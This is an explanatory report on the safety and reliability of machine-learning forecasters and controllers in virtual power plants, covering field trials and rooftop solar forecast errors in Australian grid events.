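# Safety and reliability of AI controllers in distributed energy resources and virtual power plants

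## How a virtual power plant works and where machine learning enters it

A virtual power plant (VPP) is a large group of small electrical devices that software coordinates to do a job that a power station would otherwise do. The devices include rooftop solar panels, home batteries, car chargers, water heaters and thermostats, which people mostly bought for their own reasons. On a hot evening, the software may discharge several thousand batteries and let several thousand living rooms warm by a degree or two, which relieves the grid about as much as starting a gas turbine. In *Virtual Power Plant Architecture and Resilient Design*, a report from Idaho National Laboratory, Culler, Stolworthy and colleagues (2026) trace the idea back to schemes such as one run by a New Hampshire cooperative that was interrupting its members' water heaters in 1979.

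Learned controllers are newer. Their forecasts or actions come from a model fitted to data, rather than from fixed rules or from optimisation over a model that an engineer wrote by hand. How much harm such a controller can do depends a good deal on which step of the work it performs.

### The physical task

An electricity grid's wires store almost no energy, so supply has to match demand at every moment. When demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the frequency of the alternating current drops. Excess supply raises the frequency. Operators keep it within a narrow band and hold reserve, which is generating or demand-reducing capacity kept back to cover forecast errors and equipment failures.

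Local networks have their own limits, even when total supply and demand balance. The cable and transformer that feed a street overheat if they carry too much current, and voltage has to stay within limits at every house along the line. Heavy use lowers the voltage towards the far end, while rooftop solar raises it. A VPP can therefore help the system as a whole while overloading a street, for instance by charging every electric car there as soon as the price of power falls.

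Rooftop solar is also usually visible to the grid operator only as a reduction in demand, because it is behind-the-meter solar, meaning that it generates electricity on the customer's side of the meter. The operator measures net demand, which is electricity use minus that generation, and the rest of the grid must supply it. When clouds cover a sunny suburb, solar output falls and net demand rises, which looks the same from the control room as customers using more electricity.

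How much a VPP can do depends on its devices. *Navigating the Physics of Virtual Power Plants* (Almassalkhi, Hines and colleagues, 2025) describes a resource's flexibility by how much power it can reach, how long it can hold that power and how fast it gets there. A full battery rated at one megawatt and one megawatt-hour can deliver its full power for an hour, or a tenth of that power for ten hours. Air conditioners are less flexible because they come back on as the houses get hot. In a simulation of 1,000 of them on a 30 °C day, raising every thermostat by 2 °C cut demand by 1.5 MW for three hours, but no simple schedule of thermostat changes could hold a 2 MW cut for that long.

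### Four layers

Culler and colleagues sort the parties into four layers, following a US Department of Energy scheme. The bottom layer is the customers, who host the distributed energy resources (DERs). A DER is a small generator, battery or controllable load connected to the local distribution network or behind a customer's meter. Its main role is to serve the household, and supporting the grid is secondary.

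The VPP provider, usually an aggregator, enrols customers' devices, runs the VPP and is responsible for its delivery. Some aggregators, such as Tesla and Sunrun, make or sell the devices they coordinate. Others, such as Voltus, enrol equipment from many makers, and some utilities act as the provider themselves. The provider's platform reaches the devices over Wi-Fi or mobile networks, often through the manufacturer's programming interface.

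The third layer is the distribution operator, normally the local utility, which manages the street-level wires. It uses a DER management system (DERMS), software that monitors and directs DERs on its network. The top layer is the bulk system operator, which runs the transmission grid and, in many regions, a wholesale market. ERCOT does this for most of Texas, and PJM for all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia. A 2020 federal order requires the regional market operators it covers to let aggregators bid, though the slowest region has proposed to finish implementing it only in 2029 or 2030. Elsewhere, the aggregator sells to the utility under contract, or the utility runs the programme on its own platform or a vendor's.

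No layer has complete information about the system. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) explains that PJM can follow load at each pricing point of its grid but has no customer-level data. Conversely, in the arrangement most common today, according to Almassalkhi and colleagues, the aggregator dispatches devices without knowing the condition of the local network they connect to. Better training does not solve this, because a model cannot respect a cable limit if it isn't given the limit or the measurements.

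### How large VPPs have become

The industry most often quotes figures from the research firm Wood Mackenzie. For 2025, the firm counted 1,940 VPP deployments in North America with 37.5 GW of capacity, up from 1,459 deployments and 33 GW a year earlier, according to Energy-Storage.news' *North American virtual power plants added 4.5GW of new capacity in 2024* (2025). Wood Mackenzie's 2026 report gives a capacity of 47.2 GW, up 25.9%, according to T&D World's *Virtual Power Plant Capacity Increases 25.9% Year-Over-Year to 47.2 GW*. Project counts depend on how a project is defined, and Culler and colleagues also cite a figure of just over 500 for the United States.

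Most of this capacity is outside homes. Residential customers supplied 10.2% of VPP capacity in wholesale markets in 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie figures reported by the American Public Power Association, and that share more than doubled in the 2026 count. It could grow further, since about 3.8% of American households have rooftop solar, fewer than 1% have a battery and just over 13% have a smart thermostat. None of these figures shows how much of the capacity is run by a learned controller, because a gigawatt of thermostats on a fixed timetable counts the same as a gigawatt controlled by a neural network.

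### One dispatch, from weather data to payment

Suppose a utility expects electricity supply to be tight tomorrow evening, when air conditioners will still be running as solar output falls. The aggregator's software starts with a weather forecast, past meter readings, the charge in each battery and the time each car owner plans to leave. It uses these to forecast how much electricity its customers will use, how much their panels will produce and how many devices will respond. The utility and the bulk operator also make their own forecasts. A learned model fits most naturally at this forecasting step, and its errors affect every later step.

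The aggregator then commits to a quantity for certain hours, and the software schedules the devices by dividing that quantity among them. In one test by EnergyHub, an American aggregator and DERMS vendor, the software split about 10,000 thermostats into groups and used an optimiser to compute a timetable of temperature changes for each group, so that homes cooled early in the afternoon and used less electricity from 4 to 7 p.m. A learned model could replace the optimiser, either by imitating its answers or by learning its own policy.

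The software then sends each device a command, such as a power level for a battery, a new temperature for a thermostat, or an instruction to start or stop for a car charger. Communication and computing delays for a fleet of thermostats run to minutes, which is fast enough to manage an evening peak but too slow to correct frequency within seconds. The software may have to revise its plan as conditions change during the day. In another EnergyHub trial, with about 60 electric cars, it collected data from the vehicles every 15 minutes, drew up a new charging plan for the fleet and sent out only the plan's first step. A learned controller at this stage would choose physical actions, and its mistakes would directly affect the grid unless someone had built in a check.

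The last step is metering and payment. A meter can measure a battery's output directly, but a thermostat's contribution is electricity that the customer did not use. The aggregator and its buyer therefore need a baseline, which is an estimate of what the customer would have used without the dispatch. If the baseline is 3 kW and the meter reads 1 kW, the customer has delivered 2 kW. A learned model may supply this estimate too. Errors in the baseline first make payments wrong, and affect the power system only later, when planners rely on a cut in demand that was partly an estimation error. Some programmes reduce the problem, such as ConnectedSolutions in Massachusetts, which pays a fixed sum for thermostats and pays for batteries by performance.

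### Forecasting, optimising and learning by trial

Supervised forecasting fits a model to past examples with known answers. The inputs might be temperature, cloud cover, the hour and the day of the week, and the answer would be the demand that followed. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its predictions for past days are as close as possible to what happened. The model then predicts well as long as the future resembles that past. A difference between the conditions in the training data and those in which the model is used is called distribution shift. PJM experienced a large shift between March and May 2020, when pandemic restrictions lowered weekday peak demand by 10.4% on average. Walter and colleagues add that a model's accuracy can decline gradually, which makes it hard to say when staff should retrain it or go back to an older system.

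Model-based optimisation starts from equations written by an engineer. The main equation for a car battery sets the charge at the next step equal to the present charge plus the energy added (efficiency times power times step length) divided by the battery's capacity. With the values that Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues (2024) used for an emulated car in *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning, model predictive control* (60 kWh, 7.4 kW, 95% efficiency), an hour of full charging adds about 12 percentage points. The optimiser searches for the cheapest plan that satisfies the equations and keeps every quantity within its limits. Model predictive control (MPC) repeats the search at each step with new measurements and carries out only the first move, as in the car-charging trial. In *Stochastic Virtual Power Plant Dispatch via Temporally Aggregated Distributed Predictive Control*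 (2026), planning 24 hours in five-minute steps means 288 decisions for each device, and the paper runs such a planner through a simulated year of Austrian prices, demand, wind and sun. Limits enter as hard conditions, which is the method's great attraction for safety, but they protect only if the equations and the input data are right.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a controller learns by trying actions, usually in a simulator, and receiving a numerical reward after each, such as the money saved minus a penalty for a cold house. Training searches for the policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation, with the highest expected total G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. The controller needs no hand-written model of the house, and once trained it chooses actions almost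 instantly. But trial and error in a real home would make the occupants uncomfortable, so developers train in simulators, and making an accurate simulator of each building takes about as much labour as writing the model RL was supposed to make unnecessary. If a limit appears only as a penalty in the reward, the policy may also violate it when doing so raises the total reward.

These methods can be combined. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) write that the boundary between MPC and RL that learns a model of its environment is blurry, because many MPC systems now also fit their equations to data. Another hybrid trains a model on an optimiser's past solutions so that it can predict new ones quickly. In *Learning to Optimally Dispatch Power*, Boero, Diaz and colleagues (2025) tested this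 approach on nearly two years of records from Uruguay's national grid, where the task was to set reactive power to hold voltages and reduce losses. Prediction errors were significantly higher on real demand and generation data than on synthetic data.

### What is in use, and what is still an experiment

ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) defines AI as any technique that lets machines mimic human intelligence. This definition covers all the methods above and even a good set of fixed rules, so a vendor's claim to use AI is no evidence that a learned model sends commands to anything. Operators' own accounts are more useful and more restrained.

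In August 2025, ERCOT was using two machine-learning tools. One forecasts how much charge the batteries on its system hold, individually and in total, and the other forecasts the consumption of large flexible loads. Both look ahead two hours, a day and a week. They average the forecasts of several models and add a neural network for some extreme weather. Staff use them to analyse market conditions. ERCOT also lists a detector of faulty market prices among its current uses of machine learning, but it was still developing the detector and relied on a rule-based system in the meantime. It mentions small customer-side devices only among potential uses, suggesting that a model might detect DER activity from drops in substation load when prices rise. It also lists helping with its real-time grid optimisation as only a potential use.

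PJM's record in 2024 was even thinner. A team of volunteers found that XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, forecast power exchanges with certain neighbouring grids exceptionally well, but PJM ended the project because nobody had time to maintain the model. A second project could track a storm across the region through anomalies in local demand. PJM stopped that project too, because it gave operators no guidance on how to respond to the anomalies. Work on load forecasting with machine learning was continuing as analysis. Walter and colleagues attribute the decisions to stop far more to staffing and usefulness than to accuracy.

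Neither paper covers what runs inside aggregators' platforms, and learned forecasts may well be commoner there. The published field cases of VPP control, however, rest on other methods. Besides the thermostats and the cars, Almassalkhi and colleagues describe 223 water heaters that followed a frequency signal in December 2021. Each heater asked for a few minutes of power, more often the colder its water, and the coordinator accepted or refused. That is a clever rule with feedback, and nothing in the description calls for a learned policy. (All three cases come from EnergyHub or a start-up it later bought.)

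Learned controllers have been tested in real buildings in small trials. Mulayim and colleagues ran an RL controller and an MPC controller for a month each on the heat pump of one occupied house in Indiana. Compared with a constant thermostat setting, RL saved 20.9% of heating energy (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 38.3%) and MPC saved 18.1% (4.4 to 30.9%), so the trial can't show which saves more energy. MPC kept the house acceptably comfortable, but under RL the house was cooler and the occupants complained three times. RL required less labour, with an estimated two days of control work for a new house compared with five for MPC. The researchers found only 43 days of earlier peer-reviewed residential field tests of RL, across four studies.

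That count is a little strict. Ruddick and colleagues list an RL controller for hot water in 19 Dutch houses, and a four-week trial in which an RL coordinator managed the demand of eight residential buildings while a conventional dispatcher overrode actions that threatened comfort. The eight-building trial is about the closest published example of a VPP under learned control. Their own experiment used four replicas of a house's electrical installation, with real batteries and solar panels, and electric heaters to imitate the household and its car. The costs of simple rules, MPC and a decision tree fitted to data were within 0.6% of one another. RL cost 25.5% more, though it was still in training. It also drew 593.9 Wh beyond the grid limit, against 27.1 Wh for the decision tree. The decision tree had the best safety record of the four and was also a learned controller, so knowing that a controller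 is learned is not enough to judge its safety.

Apart from these trials, the work is in simulation, sometimes with real data. *Degradation-Aware Frequency Regulation of a Heterogeneous Battery Fleet via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its controller on a PJM signal recorded in 2013. *End-to-End Battery Dispatch with Exact Rainflow Degradation via Mixed-Integer Differentiable Predictive Control* (2026) assesses a learned policy on 3,650 battery-days from three utility regions. The policy fell 11.3% short of the benchmark when trained on a single battery and 3.33% short when trained on the whole fleet. A VPP with a learner in every home would need several learned controllers to act together, and *Control of Renewable Energy Communities using AI and Real-World Data* (2025) reports no known real-world application of this. Research on transmission grids is no more advanced. *RL2Grid* (2025),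 a simulated test built with European grid operators, reports that existing RL methods struggle with the hard physical limits of real systems. The largest learned-control trial described here covered 19 houses, whereas an ordinary optimiser controlled a fleet of about 10,000 thermostats.

### Four kinds of harm

The mildest and probably the most frequent harm is that the VPP supplies less power than the aggregator sold, and the operator has to draw on reserve. A bad forecast can cause this, but so can customers, since Almassalkhi and colleagues point out that people who get small payments for tolerating warm houses may opt out in large numbers.

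A second harm is a broken network limit, when a dispatch overloads a transformer or pushes voltage out of range. Sometimes this is deliberate. The car-charging software in EnergyHub's trial had a soft group limit, which it would exceed if necessary to give drivers the charge they had requested.

Customers can also lose their backup power if an outage starts soon after their batteries have discharged to help meet the evening peak. Green Mountain Power, a Vermont utility, has enrolled more than 4,800 customers in a scheme whose batteries are meant to power a home through an outage, and it also uses its customers' batteries to reduce what it pays for capacity.

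The most serious harm is a wider outage, in which a shortfall or sudden swing in power exceeds what reserves can absorb and customers who never joined a VPP lose power. Operators sometimes disconnect customers deliberately to prevent a larger outage. This happened in 2022 because of a violent windstorm, not a VPP. With 16 transmission lines or other facilities out of service, PJM ordered American Electric Power to disconnect customers in advance because the risk of cascading failures had grown too high.

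Any of these can happen without a learned model being at fault. A device may break, a market rule may reward the wrong behaviour, or a message may fail to arrive. Mulayim and colleagues describe another team's comparison of advanced controllers in a commercial test building, where the control algorithms were sound and failures often came from operational problems, such as errors in the programming interfaces between systems.

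## Forecasting rooftop solar that the operator cannot see

A VPP's evening plan relies on a forecast of net demand. Where many roofs have solar panels, that forecast depends on an estimate of how much sunlight will reach them. Akman (2025), in *Recent Developments in Incorporating Weather for Operational Forecasting at AEMO*, counts 22,780 MW of rooftop panels on about 3.5 million homes in Australia's National Electricity Market, which supplies the east and south of the country. The market's coal plants have slightly less capacity. Akman works for the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs both the grid and the market, and describes the rooftop capacity as operationally "invisible".

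AEMO has little live information about rooftop panels, so software has to estimate what they are producing now and predict what they will produce over the next minutes, hours and days. Learned models can do both, but estimating current output is harder than it sounds.

### Estimating present output

A household's main meter records the electricity the home uses minus what its panels generate, so it doesn't show either amount separately. If 1 kW is flowing out of the house at noon, the panels may be producing 2 kW while the home uses 1 kW, or 4 kW while it uses 3 kW. A model can learn to separate generation from use with data from homes that have a second meter on the panels, by fitting how generation varies with sunlight and how use varies with temperature and time of day. The estimates are least certain on hot, bright afternoons, when sunshine raises both solar output and air conditioning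 use. A home battery adds a third unknown, and when a VPP dispatches it, the change in the meter reading can resemble one caused by the weather.

AEMO estimates rooftop solar output for whole regions by scaling up from a sample. AEMO's *Australian Solar Energy Forecasting System* lists the inputs as measured output from selected households on two monitoring services, images from the Himawari weather satellites, and a public register of installed capacity by postcode. If sample panels rated at 2 MW in total are producing 1.2 MW, they are at 60% of capacity, and a postcode with 50 MW of panels is probably producing about 30 MW. A second, independent estimate uses the satellite images instead of the sample. This is a useful check because people who share their solar data online may well look after their panels better than most owners do.

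AEMO publishes both estimates every half hour, with a half-hour delay. A bank of cloud can cross a city in that time. Akman's slides set out a plan to add five-minute estimates by December 2025 and to supplement the single outside supplier with an in-house system.

AEMO calls these figures "estimated actuals". Forecasters train and score their models against them because no true measurement exists. If the capacity register is 5% too low, the estimate and the forecast will both be 5% too low, so the forecast will still score well. The missing solar will appear as an unexplained dip in net demand on sunny days.

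### From a weather forecast to net demand

Over the next few minutes, software can extrapolate from recent output or from the movement of clouds in satellite images. Further ahead it needs a numerical weather model, which simulates the atmosphere on a grid, and a power model to convert the predicted weather into megawatts. Sheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *R²Energy*, use a simple physical formula of this kind as a baseline. Multiplied by installed capacity, it reads

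P = C × (R / 1000) × [1 − 0.0035 × (T − 25)],

where C is the capacity in megawatts, R is the sunlight in watts per square metre and T is the air temperature in degrees Celsius. The last factor is there because panels lose efficiency as they warm.

Errors in the inputs multiply. In sunlight of 800 W/m², a region with 5,000 MW of panels at 35 °C produces 3,860 MW. If the register lists only 4,750 MW, the formula gives 3,667 MW, which is 193 MW too low. If an unexpected cloud then cuts the sunlight to 500 W/m², true output falls to about 2,410 MW while the forecast stays at 3,667 MW, about 1,250 MW too high. With the correct capacity figure, the forecast would have been nearly 1,450 MW too high. The register's error partly offset the weather error, and a model tuned on such days can end up accurate only because its errors cancel. Temperature matters much less, since a mistake of 10 °C changes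 the forecast by about 3.5% of what the panels would produce at 25 °C. The formula also ignores shade, dirt and the direction each roof faces. A learned power model can account for these if its training data reflect them.

Installed capacity also keeps growing. South Australia had 1,510 MW of rooftop panels in October 2020 and 2,583 MW four years later, according to Akman. The same cloud now removes about 1.7 times as much power, so the data distribution shifts even if the weather does not change. Predicting output as a share of capacity avoids part of this problem, but only if the register of installed panels is up to date. The relation between sunlight and output also no longer holds when somebody switches panels off, as happened during South Australia's emergency solar curtailment in March 2021.

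The error in predicted net demand is the error in predicted use minus the error in predicted solar. On a hot afternoon, both errors can make the net demand forecast too low, as when people run their air conditioners harder than expected and cloud arrives early. *Enhanced tools necessary for managing a high distributed solar photovoltaic electricity system* (Panicciari, Curtis and Grantham) examined forecasts for noon in South Australia, made twelve hours ahead, between 2020 and 2025. Errors in the rooftop solar forecast had a correlation of −0.81 with errors in the net demand forecast, so they statistically account for about two thirds of the variance in net demand errors (0.81² ≈ 0.66). Part of this correlation arises because the rooftop forecast is an input to the net demand forecast.

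Rooftop output can also rise unexpectedly. On 17 October 2024, clouds over Adelaide dispersed in the early afternoon. Rooftop output rose by 781 MW in half an hour and net demand fell by 598 MW, according to Panicciari and colleagues at AEMO. Relative to installed capacity, it was the state's largest half-hour swing since at least 2021.

### How learned models do in storms and heatwaves

*R²Energy* (February 2026) is a benchmark, a shared data set and rules for comparing forecasting models. It holds 10.7 million hourly records from 902 wind and solar stations in four Chinese provinces, 539 of them solar. Sheng and colleagues compared 16 methods. Thirteen were learned models, mostly neural networks. The others were the solar formula above, a power curve for a standard wind turbine, and a rule that repeats the output from the same hour of the previous day. They trained on the earliest 70% of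 each station's data, tuned on the next 10% and tested on the rest. They ran each learned model five times from different random starting points.

The score is the average absolute error as a fraction of a station's capacity. For the 242 solar stations in Anhui province, the learned models mostly had clearly lower errors than the formula on average days. A GRU, a compact neural network that processes the hours in order, had an error of 0.0527 one hour ahead, against 0.1283 for the formula. A day ahead, the errors were 0.0844 and 0.1272.

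What makes the benchmark useful here is that Sheng and colleagues also labelled rainstorms (at least 50 mm of rain within twelve hours) and heatwaves (for instance, three days in a row above 35 °C) and scored them separately. These are some of the day-ahead errors for the Anhui solar stations:

| Method | Normal weather | Heatwave | Rainstorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar formula | 0.1269 | 0.1309 | 0.0687 |
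| Repeat yesterday | 0.1397 | 0.0697 | 0.2064 |
| GRU | 0.0871 | 0.0680 | 0.0680 |
| Simple recurrent network | 0.0885 | 0.0711 | 0.0615 |
| Autoformer | 0.1272 | 0.0968 | 0.0866 |

In rainstorms, only one of the 13 learned models, the simple recurrent network, clearly did better than the formula, with an error about 10% lower. The GRU's error was 1% lower, but that difference is smaller than the variation between its own runs. The other 11 models did worse than the formula, two of them by less than 1%. Autoformer, a more elaborate model from the transformer family, had an error 26% higher. The paper's discussion describes the formula as failing to follow fast-moving clouds, but its table of results does not support this.

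The errors in storms look small only because the panels were producing little power. In Shanxi, another of the provinces, rainstorms held the midday peak below 30% of capacity, less than half its normal level. The learned models probably struggle with storms partly because the data contain so few of them. Rainstorm hours make up about 0.4% of the Anhui solar records, so a model can fit them badly with almost no effect on its average score.

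During heatwaves, the GRU's error was only 2.4% lower than that of simply repeating yesterday's output (0.0680 against 0.0697). Repeating yesterday's output works well then because heatwaves tend to bring one clear day after another. The paper reports a 48% improvement for the GRU, but that is relative to the formula, which does poorly in heatwaves.

At the Anhui wind stations, the best learned model had a rainstorm error of 0.1497, against 0.2720 for the turbine curve, so learned models do not generally fail in storms. Retraining is risky, however, because the same design fitted to the same data can come out good or useless depending on its random starting point. On the one-hour solar task, the LSTM, a popular network, had an average error of 0.2170 with a standard deviation of 0.135 across five runs. The GRU's runs differed by about 0.001.

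The benchmark leaves out most of what makes rooftop solar difficult to forecast. Its stations have meters, and their capacity at each hour is known. Sheng and colleagues discarded every stretch of data with a missing, frozen or statistically unusual reading, which makes the comparison cleaner but may also have removed some real extremes. Most importantly, they gave the models reanalysis weather, which is reconstructed afterwards from observations, instead of a forecast, to separate the power model's errors from the weather model's. The storm results therefore show how well each method converts known weather into power, whereas an operator has to work from a forecast. Hourly averages also smooth over the minutes in which a cloud front arrives, and the problems in both of the Australian cases below arose in those minutes.

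### Adelaide, 13 January 2021

At about 10.30 on a summer morning, a band of cloud crossed Adelaide. Weather models had predicted it, but it was thicker than forecast. Solar output fell by about 420 MW in less than half an hour, according to pv magazine Australia. That figure includes large solar farms, though accounts often give it as the loss of rooftop output. WattClarity's *Yesterday's unexpected loss of ~500MW of rooftop PV in South Australia* (2021), written the next day on an Australian electricity-market website, put the rooftop loss alone at about 500 MW. The two estimates are hard to reconcile because nobody had metered the rooftop output.

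Net demand, which is easier to establish, reached 1,506 MW in that half hour, 45% above the 1,042 MW forecast less than an hour earlier. The price rose above A$1,000 per megawatt-hour for two five-minute intervals, on a morning when the half-hourly price had been about A$21. The cloud moved on after about 90 minutes, and solar output rose by about 840 MW over the next hour and a half.

No customers lost power because of the cloud. AEMO described the price spike as a normal market response. It said that reserves were available, that frequency and system security were not affected, and that its forecasts adjusted quickly after the initial error. The head of Solcast, a company that sells solar forecasts, told pv magazine Australia that the weather models had predicted the event and its timing about right but had misjudged the thickness of the cloud. He had a commercial interest in the subject,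 but his explanation fits the sequence of events. If he is right, the error came from the weather input, and even a perfect learned power model would have missed the drop.

On the same morning, two generating units at the Callide C power station in Queensland tripped within moments of each other, cutting supply by about 800 MW. AEMO then treated a repeat of the double trip as a credible event, so it had to run the grid to withstand one. WattClarity pointed out that the cloud had cut supply by more than half as much without prompting a similar step. Operators' rules for sudden losses were developed for equipment failures and don't cover a cloud passing over a city.

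### Queensland, 22 January 2024

Three years later, a similar surprise came on a much worse day. Brisbane was exceptionally hot and humid, with an apparent temperature of 42.5 °C at one of its airports in the early afternoon. Queensland's net demand reached 11,005 MW in the half hour to 17:00, 935 MW above the previous record, according to AEMO's *Quarterly Energy Dynamics Q1 2024* (2024). WattClarity's *Putting Monday's record-breaking demand in QLD into context* (2024) noted that in August 2023 AEMO had forecast a one-in-two-year peak of 9,932 MW for the coming summer.

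The most detailed account is WattClarity's *A case study into reserve uncertainty during peak demand events*, Dan Lee's summary of a conference paper he wrote with Joe Lane. Rooftop output had been among the highest of the season at midday. From about 16:00 a dense band of cloud moved north over Brisbane, and output fell by more than 1,500 MW an hour, the steepest drop of the summer. The rate comes from AEMO's half-hourly estimates, so output fell by more than 750 MW between one estimate and the next. Operators could see the loss only as a rise in net demand, when air conditioners were already pushing demand up.

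AEMO's forecasts for 16:00 to 17:00 were up to 750 MW too low even one hour ahead, an error beyond the 99th percentile for that summer. At 14:26 AEMO had warned that reserve would fall short of the required 631 MW that evening. At 16:00, just before the rooftop output collapsed, it downgraded the warning. The downgrade mattered because AEMO can call on its emergency reserve contracts at short notice only if it forecasts a serious shortfall at least three hours ahead. AEMO never opened negotiations for those contracts.

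Spare generation fell to its lowest point, 425 MW, at 18:30. The margin would have been smaller if a scheme run by the state's network company, working as a VPP, had not turned down up to 280 MW of air conditioning. Faults on local networks had also reduced demand by cutting power to more than 40,000 properties. AEMO did not order any disconnections.

UQ Gas and Energy Transition Research Centre's *New study highlights reserve uncertainties during peak demand events in the NEM* (2025), also by Lee, states that the low forecasts contributed to a premature downgrade. The longer account treats this connection as likely but not demonstrated, because the reserve mechanism formally relies on a different forecast series from the one the paper analysed. The timing also makes the forecast's role less clear, since by 18:30 the sun was setting and rooftop panels would have produced very little even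 under a clear sky. WattClarity attributes the shrinking margin in those last two hours to falling wind and solar output, limits on imports and other supply problems. The cloud mainly brought the peak forward. Queensland's summer demand usually peaks between 17:30 and 18:30, so a VPP that had saved its batteries for 18:00 would have discharged them too late.

### Was a learned model to blame?

As one explanation, Lee writes that some evidence suggests AEMO moved to machine-learning models around this time, so their early training data may not have represented such extreme weather. This would be a clear example of distribution shift. However, he is tentative about this explanation and does not identify the evidence.

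AEMO's documents neither confirm nor refute it. The demand section of its quarterly report attributes the summer's high demand to cooling and puts rooftop output in the record half hour at 1,000 MW, but does not discuss the forecast. Akman's slides show that AEMO was feeding weather scenarios into a machine-learning demand model by June 2025, but do not give its adoption date or describe its training data. CSIRO's *Operational Demand Forecasting Using Ensemble Learning* describes an earlier stage, a research project with AEMO on choosing and combining models to forecast day-ahead demand. None of these sources establishes which model produced the forecast on 22 January 2024.

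The pattern over several years is suggestive at best. WattClarity's *The long-term trend of forecast errors for daily peak demand in QLD* compared forecasts made three hours ahead with the actual daily peak over seven summers. Errors were largest on the days of highest demand, and forecasts were notably too low in the summer of 2023–24, which was also Queensland's first under a strong El Niño after several milder years. Forecasts of the daily peaks improved somewhat the next summer, as expected if the models had since learned from hot days. But Lee's other article reports that average forecast performance appeared to worsen again that summer, which fits the theory less well.

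More generally, the possibility should be taken seriously because a record is by definition outside the range of the training data. Models that combine decision trees are especially limited here, because they build their predictions from past outcomes and seldom predict a value far above the highest they were trained on. Akman does not say what type of model AEMO uses. Still, any forecasting method without data on the cloud would have had difficulty predicting the effect of late-afternoon cloud over a city with the air conditioning on full.

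Live metering would only partly help, because clouds are hard to forecast even for large solar farms that have meters. On 31 October 2025, these farms produced 755 MW less than their dispatch targets across the National Electricity Market, and frequency dropped to 49.84 Hz, outside its normal band. WattClarity's *'Sometimes diversity does not help' … such as on Friday 31st October 2025* (2025) paraphrases AEMO's explanation that the forecast had the cloud's arrival time slightly wrong in New South Wales, and that clouds formed unexpectedly in Queensland.

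### Forecasting a range

Akman says one of AEMO's difficulties is that weather providers tune their forecasts to minimise average error, so the forecasts do badly at extremes and abrupt changes. For example, suppose there is an 80% chance that a cloud band will be thin, leaving 2,500 MW of rooftop output, and a 20% chance that it will be thick, leaving 1,000 MW. A provider that minimises expected squared error will forecast the mean, 2,200 MW, which matches neither outcome. If it minimises expected absolute error instead, it will forecast the median, 2,500 MW, which takes no account of the possible thick cloud.

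A quantile forecast includes the bad case. The τ-quantile is the value q below which the outcome will fall with probability τ. AEMO publishes its rooftop solar forecasts in this form. Its "90% probability of exceedance" figure is the 10% quantile, the level that output should fall below only one time in ten.

To train a model to produce quantiles, developers use the pinball loss. For an outcome y and a forecast q, it is

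- τ × (y − q) if y is at or above q;
- (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q.

With τ = 0.1 and a forecast of 2,000 MW, the loss is 0.1 × 500 = 50 if output is 2,500 MW and 0.9 × 500 = 450 if it is 1,500 MW. The loss for a shortfall is nine times the loss for an equal excess, so training pushes the estimate down. It stops where the slope of the expected loss is zero. That slope is F(q) − τ, where F(q) is the probability that output is at or below the estimate q, so it is zero exactly when that probability equals τ.

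That holds for the distribution the model was trained on. If storms were rare in the data, or the model fitted them poorly, its 10% quantile may be far too high on a stormy day. Conformal prediction corrects a model's range using its errors on days it was not trained on. The forecaster sets aside n calibration days, computes the absolute error on each and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For a 90% interval, the margin is the error in position k = ⌈0.9 × (n + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. The interval is the forecast plus or minus that margin. It will contain the outcome at least 90% of the time, whatever the model and however the errors are distributed, if the new day is exchangeable with the calibration days, which loosely means that shuffling all the days together would not change their statistics.

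The guarantee assumes very little, but it applies to the average over all days. Suppose 10 of 500 calibration days are stormy. Then k = ⌈0.9 × 501⌉ = 451, so the margin is the 451st smallest error, and 49 days have larger ones. If those 49 include all 10 stormy days, the interval misses every stormy day and 39 of the 490 ordinary days (8%). It is still valid, because it covers 451 of the 500 days, or 90.2%.

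A record-breaking day is worse still because it is not exchangeable with the days before it, so even the average guarantee no longer holds. Queensland's reserve warnings already included the Forecast Uncertainty Measure, a safety margin derived from probabilistic forecasts. WattClarity observes that this margin is not necessarily designed to capture a late change such as a sudden loss of rooftop output.

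### Improving the range on bad days

The obvious fix is to calibrate storm days separately. With 10 storm days, k = ⌈0.9 × 11⌉ = 10, so the margin becomes the largest storm error on record. Coverage of future storms then averages 10/11, or 91%, up from zero. A 90% interval needs at least nine storm days, because with eight, k is 9 and there are only eight errors. The 91% is an average over possible sets of ten storms, so if the ten on record happened to be mild, the margin will be too small. The chance that true coverage is below 80% is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

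Separate calibration also requires recognising storm days in advance. On the morning of the Adelaide cloud, the forecast showed thinner cloud than actually arrived. A system that sorted days by predicted weather might have put that day in the wrong group and given it a fair-weather margin. *R²Energy* gives a rough idea of how much weather-specific treatment could improve single-number forecasts. Using the simple recurrent network instead of the GRU in rainstorms would have cut the error from 0.0680 to 0.0615, or nearly 10%. But that choice relies on knowing in hindsight both which model did better and what the weather was.

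To estimate the uncertainty in a weather forecast, forecasters can use an ensemble, which means running a weather model several times from slightly different starting conditions and measuring the spread of the results. AEMO's tool takes 12 such scenarios, updated every six hours, and passes each through its machine-learning demand model. Akman shows the result for New South Wales on 14 March 2024, when the demand forecast depended on when a cool change would reach Sydney. The main forecast put the change at 14:00, while other scenarios put it earlier, or later after a hotter peak. The 12 demand forecasts spanned about 1,500 MW, a range that a planner with only the main forecast would not have seen. The change came at 13:30, and demand was about 600 MW below the main forecast.

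A single day can't show how often the forecasts succeed, and neither Akman's slides nor AEMO's description of its rooftop system gives the share of days on which the outcome fell inside the published range. Even if the 12 scenarios were statistically perfect, the outcome would fall outside their range 2 times in 13, or about 15% of the time. The scenarios also share one demand model, so if that model underestimates air conditioning on very hot days, all 12 will be too low.

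Updating forecasts during the day can help account for clouds that are already visible. Weather models take hours to run and start from observations made the night before, whereas Solcast's system tracks clouds by satellite and updates its forecast every five or ten minutes. Solcast's chief executive said in 2021 that its error two hours ahead was typically between a third and a half that of the weather models. That would be the largest improvement mentioned in this section, but it is a vendor's figure for its own product.

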